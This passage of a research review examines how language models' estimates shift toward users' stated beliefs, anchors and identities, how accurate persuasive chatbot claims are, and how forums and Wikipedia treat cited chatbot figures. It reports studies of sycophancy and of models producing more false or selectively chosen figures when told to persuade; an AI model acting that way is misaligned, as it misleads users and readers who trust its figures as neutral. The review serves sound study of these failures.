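Here *t* is the model's probability when a third party holds the belief, and *u* is its probability when the user does. Suppose a model answers 10% with no opinion in the question, 14% when Emma believes the outcome will happen, and 22% when the user does. With natural logarithms, the log odds are −2.20, −1.82 and −1.27. Emma's belief produces a shift of 0.38, and making it the user's belief adds another 0.55. Log odds suit rare conditions, where one percentage point can double the rate, because they give more weight to changes in small probabilities. Going from 1% to 2% is a shift of 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% is a shift of 0.04.

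The models predicted how conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral, and judged whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. The last column of the table shows how the user shift would change an estimate of 10%, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Shift for a third party's belief | Further shift for the user's belief | 10% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
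| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 10.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 12.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 26.2% |

The two small Llama models did not shift their answers toward a stranger's belief but shifted them a lot toward the user's, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence. GPT-4o mini shifted mostly because somebody held the belief, and who held it made little difference. The exact sizes of these shifts depend on the method. When the researchers collected five answers per question instead of one, Llama 3.2 1B's shift toward the user's belief fell to 0.35. All six models are small or old, so the table is weak evidence about the best current chatbots.

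The comparison with a stranger is useful but imperfect. Neither Emma nor the user gives a reason for their belief, so a model could treat them identically and still be swayed far too easily. The researchers also suspect that mentioning only Emma's opinion hints at the user's own, in which case part of the third-party shift is also sycophancy. The comparison can also overstate sycophancy, because a user who asks about their own town probably does know more about it than a random stranger.

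Atwell and colleagues checked whether each model's answer followed from its other estimates. Suppose a model puts an outcome at 10% before seeing some evidence, and estimates that the evidence would turn up 80% of the time if the outcome were going to happen and 20% of the time if not. By Bayes' rule, its probability after seeing the evidence should be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. If it answers 20%, and then 28% once the user says they expect the outcome, sycophancy has moved it closer to 31% by accident. The researchers found many such cases. They also found that errors grew when a model's estimate was already too high and the user pushed it higher, but this has to be true arithmetically. Across all cases, the user's belief changed the typical error by between −3 and +6 percentage points, depending on the model.

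They also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. Its user shift fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but its shift for a third party's belief rose from about zero to 0.66. The total shift was still two thirds as large as before training, and it now occurred almost regardless of who held the belief.

### Is sycophancy a kind of updating?

That result fits Shapira and colleagues' argument that researchers have overemphasised the user. In their view, a model revises its answers in response to whatever claims the prompt contains, and sycophancy occurs when it gives one of those claims too much weight. They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on difficult multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a statement in favour of a wrong option to each question and varied who made it.

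The models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But they followed experts, reference works and other apparently credible sources far more often than either. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than the user's. Most of the models responded nearly as strongly to a user's report of a lookup tool's answer as to the tool itself. A user who writes "the CDC puts it at 20%" may therefore get more agreement than one who writes "I think it's 20%", even if the first user has misremembered the CDC's figure.

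The researchers then included questions that the models had got wrong, and had the user or the source suggest the right answer. Across both kinds of question, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Sonnet 5 did (21% of the time, compared with 78%), but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion much less often (27%, compared with 98%). Instructions not to be sycophantic also lowered agreement with both users and good sources. In open-weight models, disabling a small set of weights that supported sycophancy made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources too.

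A model trained before the July 2026 correction to the supplemental poverty rates can get the corrected rates only from a search or from the user. If the model rarely changes its answers when users disagree, it might reject a corrected rate along with users' guesses.

The pursuit of approval may still play a large part. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This shows that the models were not adjusting their answers to the audience, but it doesn't rule out an effect of approval in training, because a habit of agreeing that was rewarded then could persist when the user won't see the answer. An older result also fits poorly with the idea that models treat users' opinions as evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users'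 incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced made almost no difference. A model that was weighing opinions as evidence should have given the advanced user more weight. Those models are older, though, and a claim to expertise is easy to make.

### Certainty without reasons

A user can also push harder without adding any information, by writing "I'm certain" instead of "maybe". Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured the effect of such phrases by nudging models in opposite directions. Their score compares how often a model gives an answer, such as "yes", after each nudge:

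score = log₁₀(share of "yes" when nudged towards yes / share of "yes" when nudged towards no)

If a model answers "yes" to 60% of questions after one nudge and 30% after the other, the score is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of zero means the direction of the nudge made no difference.

The tests covered six models, with 500 items from each of three sets. On moral dilemmas posted on Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3). On contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, Gemma 3 4B had the highest average at 0.66. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06, so if anything it leaned slightly away from the user. When the models chose the better of two written answers, Mistral averaged 1.35. More certain wording generally produced higher scores, and commands raised them most consistently.

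The highest scores exaggerate the effect of a nudge. The researchers add a millionth to both shares to avoid dividing by zero, and Mistral's peak of 5.97 is what the formula gives if the model chose an option about 93% of the time after one nudge and never after the other. That is a huge effect, but adding a thousandth instead would have halved the score. The score also depends on which answer the researchers count. If "yes" falls from 99% to 90%, the score is 0.04 when they count "yes" and 1 when they count "no", which rises from 1% to 10%. The log odds in *BASIL* avoid this second problem because they shift by the same amount for both answers.

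*SWAY* has no third-party comparison either, so it measures all shifts in a model's answers, including any that are reasonable. Bhalla and Gligorić treat a response to bare certainty as a response to social pressure. But people who are certain are presumably right somewhat more often than people who are guessing, so a small shift could be defensible.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made some of them worse. A better method was to show a model ten examples in which it considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, then have it reason the same way. With the most certain wording, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. But it overcorrected Haiku, which leaned further away from the user than before.

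### What a model infers about the asker

The user may not need to state a belief to influence a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 of the most partisan questions from Pew Research Center surveys to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied a single opening phrase, "As a conservative Republican" or "As a progressive Democrat".

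| Opening phrase | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

By the researchers' main measure, the models shifted eight times as far to the right as to the left, partly because they started close to the Democratic end and had little room to move further left. They may also have already been treating the asker as someone who wanted a Democratic answer. When asked which option an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time.

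These are mostly questions of opinion, as with the stated ideologies in POLI-SHIFT, so there is no true value to compare the answers with. A model might also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated a user's political identity from the user's stated opinions, again on policy questions. Some of their 13 models were more sensitive to identity and others to opinions. When users gave both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

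Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) asked about facts in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, which makes their study more relevant to base rates. They added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, then compared the answers across groups of people. One question was whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Both models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, leaned towards the answer associated with liberals when the earlier conversation came from a woman or a Hispanic person, and towards the conservative answer when it came from an older or a Black person.

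In some of the subject areas they tested, the answers differed detectably between groups on more than half of the questions. With thousands of conversations, however, a tiny difference is detectable. The average shifts by gender and ethnicity were around 0.1 in log odds or less, and a shift of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. (Single questions could shift by more, since shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average.)

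It is also unclear what the models were reacting to. Some people may have stated their identity, and many of the conversations were about the person's values or a controversial topic, so the models could have been reacting to political views rather than a manner of speaking. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the result for Black users may not apply to Black Americans.

An accurate model can still give different people different facts. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, describing a different user each time. Each model's answers had an average similarity between 0.67 and 0.91, where 1 means identical meaning. This score isn't the share of facts the answers had in common, and the researchers did not check whether the facts were true. Answers also vary when the user stays the same, so the description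 accounts for only part of the difference.

### Does a user's belief move a prevalence estimate?

No published experiment seems to have given a model a user's belief about how common something is and measured how far the model's percentage moves. Atwell and colleagues asked for probabilities, but of single outcomes. The other tests used multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions or political stances. The design of *BASIL* would apply directly to base rates, since they can be converted to log odds just as probabilities can. Where a rate has been measured, researchers could also check whether the movement made the model's estimate more or less accurate.

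Two recent papers give some idea of what such an experiment might find. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises along with a wrong answer from the user, which in one version was a number with no argument. The wrong answers lowered the accuracy of every model tested, even though each exercise contained everything needed to check them, which is not true of a question about prevalence.

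*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that whether models adopt a user's wrong answer depends heavily on how hard it is to check. The eight models tested almost always kept to well-established facts, whatever kind of pressure the user applied. On logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. If the same pattern holds for prevalence estimates, a user's belief should hardly affect a model's figure for a widely published rate but could greatly change its figure for an obscure one.

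### The pull of a random number

Anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, is easier to study than sycophancy because the number can be random. A plainly random number contains no evidence, so any shift toward it is an error. In the classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

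Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a similar experiment with 50 factual quantities. For each one, Jhang multiplied and divided the true value by 1.5 to get a high and a low anchor. One version of the question presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. Another presented the same number as coming from a reliable source. The anchoring index compares the gap between the model's two estimates with the gap between the two anchors:

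index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 66.7. A model that estimates 130 after the high anchor and 110 after the low one has an index of ln(130/110)/ln(150/66.7), or about 0.21. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The index does not measure accuracy. Both estimates in this example are too high, and a model that answered 500 every time would have an index of 0.

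Random anchors barely moved the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The small Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946, meaning it more or less repeated the number it was given. The table shows what the indices for two open-weight models would mean for a true rate of 10%, if the estimates were centred on the truth.

| Model and answer format | Index | After an anchor of 15% | After an anchor of 6.7% |
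|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one estimate | 0.946 | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, five weighted estimates | 0.338 | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, one estimate | 0.039 | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, five weighted estimates | 0.197 | 10.8% | 9.2% |

Asking for several estimates and averaging them helped the model that was badly anchored but hurt the one that wasn't, so it isn't safe to recommend for every model.

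Jhang published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before the main data collection, which guards against choosing the analysis after seeing the results. But the plan did not include a formal test for every model. The figures for Qwen3-8B are only descriptive. For Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, the formal tests did not detect any pull from random anchors when the models gave one estimate, though there could still be a small one. GPT-6.1 Sol had no formal anchoring test because, in a preliminary round, it could already answer too many of the questions correctly.

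### Known answers and obscure rates

If a model has memorized a country's population, it can repeat that figure whatever number comes first. Its anchoring index will then be zero, even if an anchor would easily sway it on a question it couldn't answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that GPT-OSS 120B, one of Jhang's models, had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, which it could not have memorized. People have an index of about 0.49, because they use an anchor to some extent even when they know something about the answer.

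Repeating the anchor for an invented quantity is not unreasonable, since the model has no other information. Most contested base rates fall between invented quantities and well-known ones. A model asked about asthma in a particular town, for example, has probably learned the national rate and some of the risk factors, but not the local figure. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* had not yet tested such partly known rates, so the near-zero results for strong models may not extend to obscure ones.

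The same doubt applies to earlier evidence that better models resist anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which supplied 30 of Jhang's 50 questions, found that larger models and reasoning models had lower indices than smaller ones. They may have known more of the answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports a typical shift of about 7 percentage points for six small and now very old models. The shift in the experiment with the wheel was 20 points, though the questions were different.

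Resistance to an anchor also doesn't show that the model's figure is right. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong and shifted toward them when they were right but unsure. Suggesting 20% to see whether a chatbot keeps its 10% estimate for asthma therefore tests its confidence more than its accuracy. Telling it to ignore the number may not help. Jhang cites experiments by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models were still anchored after being told to ignore the anchor, so leaving the number out of the question is safer.

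## Figures supplied when a model is asked to argue one side

In the experiments on sycophancy, users asked a question and added an opinion. Someone in the middle of an argument may just type "Give me statistics that show depression is everywhere". That user has asked for one side, so a one-sided answer isn't an unprompted shift towards their view. But the figures can still mislead anyone who later reads them as a neutral estimate, especially if whoever posts them leaves out the request.

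Two large experiments on political persuasion, which appeared together in December 2025, are the best evidence on how accurate such material is.

### 707 political positions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 models argue for 707 political positions, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model for two to ten turns. A control group chatted about something harmless, such as cats. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

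The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. One was simply to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values, and an "information" instruction was to lead with evidence, data and research findings. The information instruction was the most persuasive, with an average effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction, and it produced the most factual claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers did not randomize the number of claims, so other features of the fact-heavy conversations could explain part of this link.

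Overall, the checking process rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The most persuasive models did worse when told to use information.

| Model | Accurate claims, information instruction | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

The information instruction also raised GPT-4o's output from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. Ten claims at 78% accuracy would be about eight true and two false, while 25 claims at 62% would be about 15 true and 10 false. Participants therefore read roughly twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones.

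The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. The researchers also told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would help, and this did not make it more persuasive. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this test could easily have missed an effect. If persuasion depends on the amount of apparent evidence, a model could be just as persuasive with true claims alone, provided it could find enough of them.

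A figure pasted into a forum is more like a fixed text than a conversation, and fixed texts were less persuasive. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 3.6 points more. Newer models have since replaced all 19 models tested, and no one seems to have repeated the claim-checking on current models.

### Who checked the claims

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. It was told to keep any place, date or source attached to each claim and to skip common knowledge. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted anything above 50 as accurate. To validate the process, they hired two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 messages. The fact-checkers' average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the model's.

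The correlation shows that the model and the fact-checkers ranked the messages similarly, but their estimates of how many claims were accurate could still differ. If the model had rated every message exactly 15 points higher than the fact-checkers did, the correlation would have been perfect. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made fewer inaccurate claims than the March 2025 version.

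The researchers did not score statistics separately from other claims. A claim that Parliament passed a law in 2010 would count the same as a claim that 14% of households can't afford heating, so the 81% is not an accuracy rate for figures. It is also unclear how far off a percentage had to be for its rating to fall to 50 or below. One of the eight instructions was to show that other people agreed, if possible with "concrete statistics about local support". Such figures are base rates, often obscure ones, and the scores do not show how many were right.

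### Chatbots for Harris and for Trump

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, paired 2,306 Americans with chatbots that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. They ran similar experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the American chatbots moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies. In Canada, the researchers told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Those chatbots raised the share of people who intended to vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 without that instruction.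 The instruction made no detectable difference for his opponent, Mark Carney.

A search-enabled model from Perplexity rated the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. It rated whole passages instead of individual claims, so this experiment has no separate accuracy score for statistics either. Lin and colleagues tested the system on 207 news articles, and its ratings agreed with the average of three fact-checkers better than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. However, news articles are quite different from chatbot messages.

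In the published examples, leaving out relevant facts lowered some passages' scores but not others. One pro-Harris passage cited a Pew survey in which 46% of people thought a woman president would handle education better. It scored 100, even though 54% did not choose that answer. A passage attacking a tax on unrealized capital gains scored 95, although it was called biased in the explanation of its score. A passage on Trump's promise to protect Social Security scored only 75, mainly because it did not mention earlier suggestions that he was open to cuts. Because the scores mix false statements with omissions, readers cannot use them to work out what share of the figures were right.

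In Canada, the fact-based messages scored about five points higher for accuracy than those that avoided facts. This is the opposite of what Hackenburg and colleagues found with their most persuasive models, so asking a model for facts does not always make it less accurate. The different scoring methods may explain part of the contrast, since a vague passage could get a low overall rating but contain no claims that a fact-checker could mark as wrong.

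### Football fans with ChatGPT

In both experiments the model conducted the argument, but in an online dispute a person decides what to ask the model for and what to post. To observe this, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 football fans for *Ronaldo's a poser!* to debate whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo is the better player. One fan withdrew at the start. In the 13 debates, held on a small forum, a Messi supporter and a Ronaldo supporter took turns posting before a third fan joined. The researchers allowed no outside source except ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o.

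Participants found ChatGPT too neutral for a debate and tried to make it more aggressive. One told ChatGPT it was a Messi hater, and another got it to write a poem with insulting jokes about two other participants. Some added their own insults when ChatGPT's replies were too mild. Only 23 of the 256 posts contained personal attacks.

Most of the statistics in the posts came from ChatGPT, while examples and personal observations tended to come from the fans themselves. The ban on search engines presumably increased ChatGPT's share. Fans also chose which of its figures to use. One Ronaldo supporter asked about both the Spanish league and the Champions League but posted only the Champions League figures, 140 goals in 183 games for Ronaldo and 129 in 163 for Messi, and concluded that Ronaldo was better. By the same figures, Messi scored more goals per game (0.79 to Ronaldo's 0.77), so a Messi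 supporter could have used them too.

Zeng and colleagues watched the participants' screens and saved their ChatGPT conversations, so there is little doubt about which text came from the model. The most common fallacy in the posts was drawing a sweeping conclusion from a single example, which the researchers partly attribute to selective use of ChatGPT's answers. But the study had no comparison group without ChatGPT, and fans who argue without a chatbot may commit this fallacy just as often.

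### Suspected ChatGPT comments on Reddit

It is much harder to tell who used AI on a public forum. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The posts and comments came from the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and the same months a year earlier. Comments that appeared to come from ChatGPT were substantially more likely than human comments to echo and reinforce the political stance of the original post.

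The researchers did not observe anyone using ChatGPT. They inferred it from an OpenAI detector, which estimates how likely it is that a person wrote a text. The comments it flagged were longer, more predictable and had more passive verbs, all of which are typical of AI text but also of formal human writing. As with a screening test for a rare condition, many of the flags could be wrong, because few comments can have come from ChatGPT so soon after its launch. If ChatGPT wrote 2% of the comments, and the detector flagged 90% of those and 5% of the human ones, only 27% of the flagged comments would be from ChatGPT. (These rates are invented, but previous evaluations did find the detector relatively accurate in that period.)

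Wrongly flagged comments could hide a real difference between ChatGPT and people, or create a false one if people who write formally also tend to echo the post. The researchers measured political slant by counting words and phrases that each party uses in Congress, such as "death tax" for Republicans, so a reply that repeats "death tax" to criticize the phrase could look like agreement.

If ChatGPT's comments did echo the posts, the reason may be that users asked it for replies that agreed with them. Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as sycophancy, but they could not see the prompts, so they could not rule this out.

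They also report that users became more polarized after the launch, but this may result from how they grouped people. They classified users as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, which include the "before" months of the comparison year. People who happened to sound unusually partisan in those months would tend to sound more moderate afterwards, with or without ChatGPT. In the comparison year, both groups' comments did move towards the centre after November, by 0.0029 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the year of ChatGPT's launch, they moved by 0.0003 at most. The reported polarization is the difference between the two years' movements.

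### Choosing among true figures

A model can mislead without making anything up if researchers have published several true figures. For example, three accurate surveys of the same country could find different rates of depression because they measured it in different ways.

| What the survey counted | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Depression in the past month, diagnosed in an interview | 6% |
| A high score on a symptom questionnaire | 10% |
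| Depression at any time in their life | 20% |

The selection could then happen as follows:

1. A user asks a chatbot for statistics that show depression is everywhere.
2. The model recalls or finds all three surveys.
3. It leaves out the 6% and 10% figures and replies that 20% of adults have experienced depression.
4. The user posts, "ChatGPT says one in five adults has depression."
5. A reader who wants to know how many adults are depressed now comes away with 20%, when the most relevant figure is 6%.

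The model's reply is true, so a fact-checker who looked only at that sentence would find no error. The user made it false by changing "have experienced" to "has", but a reader could easily have misunderstood the original sentence in the same way. A user who wanted to show that people exaggerate depression could get the 6% figure in an equally true reply. David Rand, a senior author of both persuasion experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

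Choosing among surveys can distort a rate even when they all use the same definition, because their results also differ by chance. The table assumes a true rate of 10% and independent surveys whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Published surveys | Lowest result, on average | Highest result, on average | Standard error of the average of all surveys |
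|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3% | 11.7% | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 6.9% | 13.1% | 0.6 points |
| 30 | 5.9% | 14.1% | 0.4 points |

As more surveys measure a rate, their average becomes more accurate, but the most extreme result gets further from the true rate. A model that can find all 30 surveys on a question can therefore estimate the rate more accurately, but it can also exaggerate it more when someone asks it to argue one side.

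### Asking the same model for the other side

Human advocates, such as lawyers and campaigners, also select evidence. Answering them used to take hours of library research, but anyone can now ask the same chatbot for the opposite case and get it in seconds. The two persuasion experiments did not include human advocates for comparison, so they do not show that models are more selective than people.

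Readers usually know which side a campaigner is on, but "according to ChatGPT" sounds neutral. Knowing that a chatbot may be arguing for one side seems to make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Grok 4.5, the warnings roughly halved the change in people's views. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

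The participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but it still changed some of their views. Warnings can also make people distrust accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. Telling people that the model was biased against their party made the corrections 28% less effective.

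Asking a model for the opposing argument works best if it can argue both sides equally well. On the psychedelics measure, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the arguments for and against. But pro-Trump statements scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than pro-Harris ones, and when 12 other models wrote opening messages, the average gap was 49 points. Either the models had less information that would support Trump, or there were fewer accurate claims to make in his favor. On average, a Trump supporter who asked for a reply to a pro-Harris post would have got less accurate material than a Harris supporter who asked for the reverse. Accuracy also rose by about 5.6 points with each message, so people who ask only once may get the least accurate answer.

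Two equally accurate answers can still leave readers without the figure they need. In the depression example, one side would cite 20% and the other 6%. Neither would have a reason to mention the 10% from the questionnaire, which might be the right figure for an argument about how many people have symptoms. As with the two child poverty rates, each figure would be right by its own definition, and their average would match neither. With 30 surveys that use the same definition, the midpoint between the lowest and highest results would usually be close to the truth, but readers who saw only 6% and 14% might conclude that nobody knows the rate.

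Both sides in the football debates used the same model, ChatGPT, and some fans pasted an opponent's post into it and asked for a reply. Their posts became similar in structure and content, and the final of the 2016 European Championship came up six times in one session. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor the two persuasion experiments tested whether reading both sides would leave someone better informed. In the persuasion experiments, each participant heard only one side from the chatbot.

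## Rules for citing a model's estimate

The football fans knew their opponents' statistics came from ChatGPT, because the researchers allowed no other outside source. In most arguments, readers depend on the person who posts a figure to say where it came from. Forums, publishers and librarians disagree about whether people should cite a chatbot for a fact. Some say a model's figure is never evidence, some would use a model only to find a source, and some accept the figure as an estimate if the person citing it discloses how they got it.

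### Never evidence

Uppsala University's *Cite using APA*, a library guide for students, advises against citing generative AI as a source because its text is generally neither reliable nor reproducible. The guide makes an exception for work that discusses the AI's answer itself. Physics Forums, a science discussion site, rejects AI-generated answers to science and maths questions even with attribution, according to the rules quoted in *A question about where shall I ask this type of questions*. The website Stop Citing AI, which the developer Judis welcomed on his blog, exists so that people can send the link to opponents who have "cited AI as a source to try and prove something".

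The main argument for this view is that citations exist to let readers trace a claim back to whoever established it. Readers can check a survey's sample, questionnaire and date for faults. A model produces its 8% without counting anyone, so readers have nothing comparable to examine.

The person who posts the figure often can't defend it either. Someone who ran a survey can explain why the rate is 8% and not 16%, but someone who asked a chatbot can only ask it again. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which sets out the rules of the discussion site LessWrong, draws on an essay arguing that AI text is not testimony because no human mind stands behind the words.

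Chatbots can also answer confidently about things that don't exist. Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives the example of the greater-toothed pademelon, a fictitious marsupial. When a user mentioned seeing one in Queensland, Google's Gemini replied that the animal lives in wildlife preserves there and is shy and nocturnal. Such an answer takes seconds to get and much longer to refute, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever posts it.

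The argument from reproducibility is weaker. Hanke objected in *ChatGPT and physics* that ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so nobody can link to a fixed text for others to check. But several chatbots now let users share a stable link to a conversation. Repeating a survey would not produce exactly the same percentage either, and both results would still be evidence.

The claim that a model's estimate is "never evidence" is too strong if taken literally. In *OpenEstimate*, combining o4-mini's estimate with five real observations usually worked better than using the observations alone, which would be very unlikely if the estimate contained no information. A forum can still refuse weak evidence for practical reasons, since its moderators can't investigate how each member got a number and a flat ban is easy to apply.

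### A way to find a source

Trevor Watkins, a librarian at George Mason University, says in the University of Toledo's *MLA/APA Quick Citation Guide for AI*, "This is a tool, not a source." Many people who object to citing chatbots don't mind others searching with them. In *ChatGPT Policy*, a Physics Forums thread, one member argues that once somebody has a reliable source, it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT or Wikipedia led them to it.

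A member of the Straight Dope message board answered a legal question with an AI-generated summary from Google, after checking it against two legal websites, and later asked in *Request* whether that was bad form. Another member replied that the two websites should have been the citation. This is hard to dispute, because citing a chatbot for a figure already confirmed in a proper source hides the better evidence.

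The method works only if people read what they find. Wikipedia's page on responsibly using large language models advises editors to read the sources themselves and write from them. It cites research in which at least half of models' responses were not fully supported by the links they provided. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* reports an older test in which ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 news articles but signalled doubt only 15 times.

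It also matters whether the link or the number came first. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can’t Fact-Check AI* (2026) describes a question put to six chatbots, of which only Copilot and Perplexity gave citations. Gemini offered a double-check button, but it ran a Google search after Gemini had answered, so the links did not show where the answer came from. This kind of check is risky for a base rate because someone who searches for support for "8%" will probably find a page that contains an 8%, perhaps for another country or age group. It is safer to search for the quantity without including the model's number.

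People who allow models only as a search tool have no figure for a rate that nobody has published. They can cite the nearest published rate and say that it covers a different group. This is often better than citing a model's estimate, but not for a condition like diabetes, whose rate varies greatly with age.

### A disclosed estimate

Another Straight Dope member defends occasionally citing GPT if the poster attributes the text and checks it against other sources. The second condition makes this view nearly the same as the previous one, because a poster who finds a source confirming the figure can cite that source. Citing a model's estimate is therefore most useful when no source exists or the published rates cover the wrong group.

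There is a good case for allowing a model's estimate in arguments where people already use informal estimates, such as a doctor's impression of how many patients miss appointments. Listeners make allowances for such estimates. A model's estimate has one advantage over the doctor's: anyone with access to the same model can ask the same question and see whether the answer is similar.

A ban on citing model estimates is also hard to enforce. Software can look for signs of AI in a paragraph, but not in a figure like "about 8%". Members can break the rule by leaving out the attribution, so the ban mostly catches people who are honest about where they got their figures. When members leave it out, readers are worse off because they see the same number without the warning that it came from a model.

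Disclosing that a figure came from a model does not make it accurate, and a citation with a version number, a date and a link can make a guess look like research. The Philosophy Forum has a rule that tries to prevent this. According to fdrake, who added it to the site's guidelines, members may refer to ChatGPT's output but can get a warning for using it as they would a news article or an academic citation.

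### What the current rules require

Wikipedia has one of the strictest policies. Its editors tightened the rules in March 2026 after more than 40 of them discussed the issue (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may no longer add AI-generated content to new or existing articles, though they can still accept a model's suggestions for improving their own prose. The site's information page, which explains its norms but is not policy, also advises against citing works that a model created, unless a reliable outlet with rigorous oversight published the work and verifiably checked its accuracy. Under this exception, an editor might be able to cite a model's estimate of a base rate if a newspaper had checked and published it, but not an estimate taken directly from a chatbot.

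Forums' rules vary more. According to *AI/LLM policy discussion*, Science Forums requires members to label AI content, confines it to a section for speculation and forbids using it to support an argument elsewhere. In *Should AI splooge be treated the same as copyrighted materials*, a moderator explains that The Straight Dope allows AI as a starting point for a conversation, but that an AI answer does not count as a factual response in its section for factual questions.

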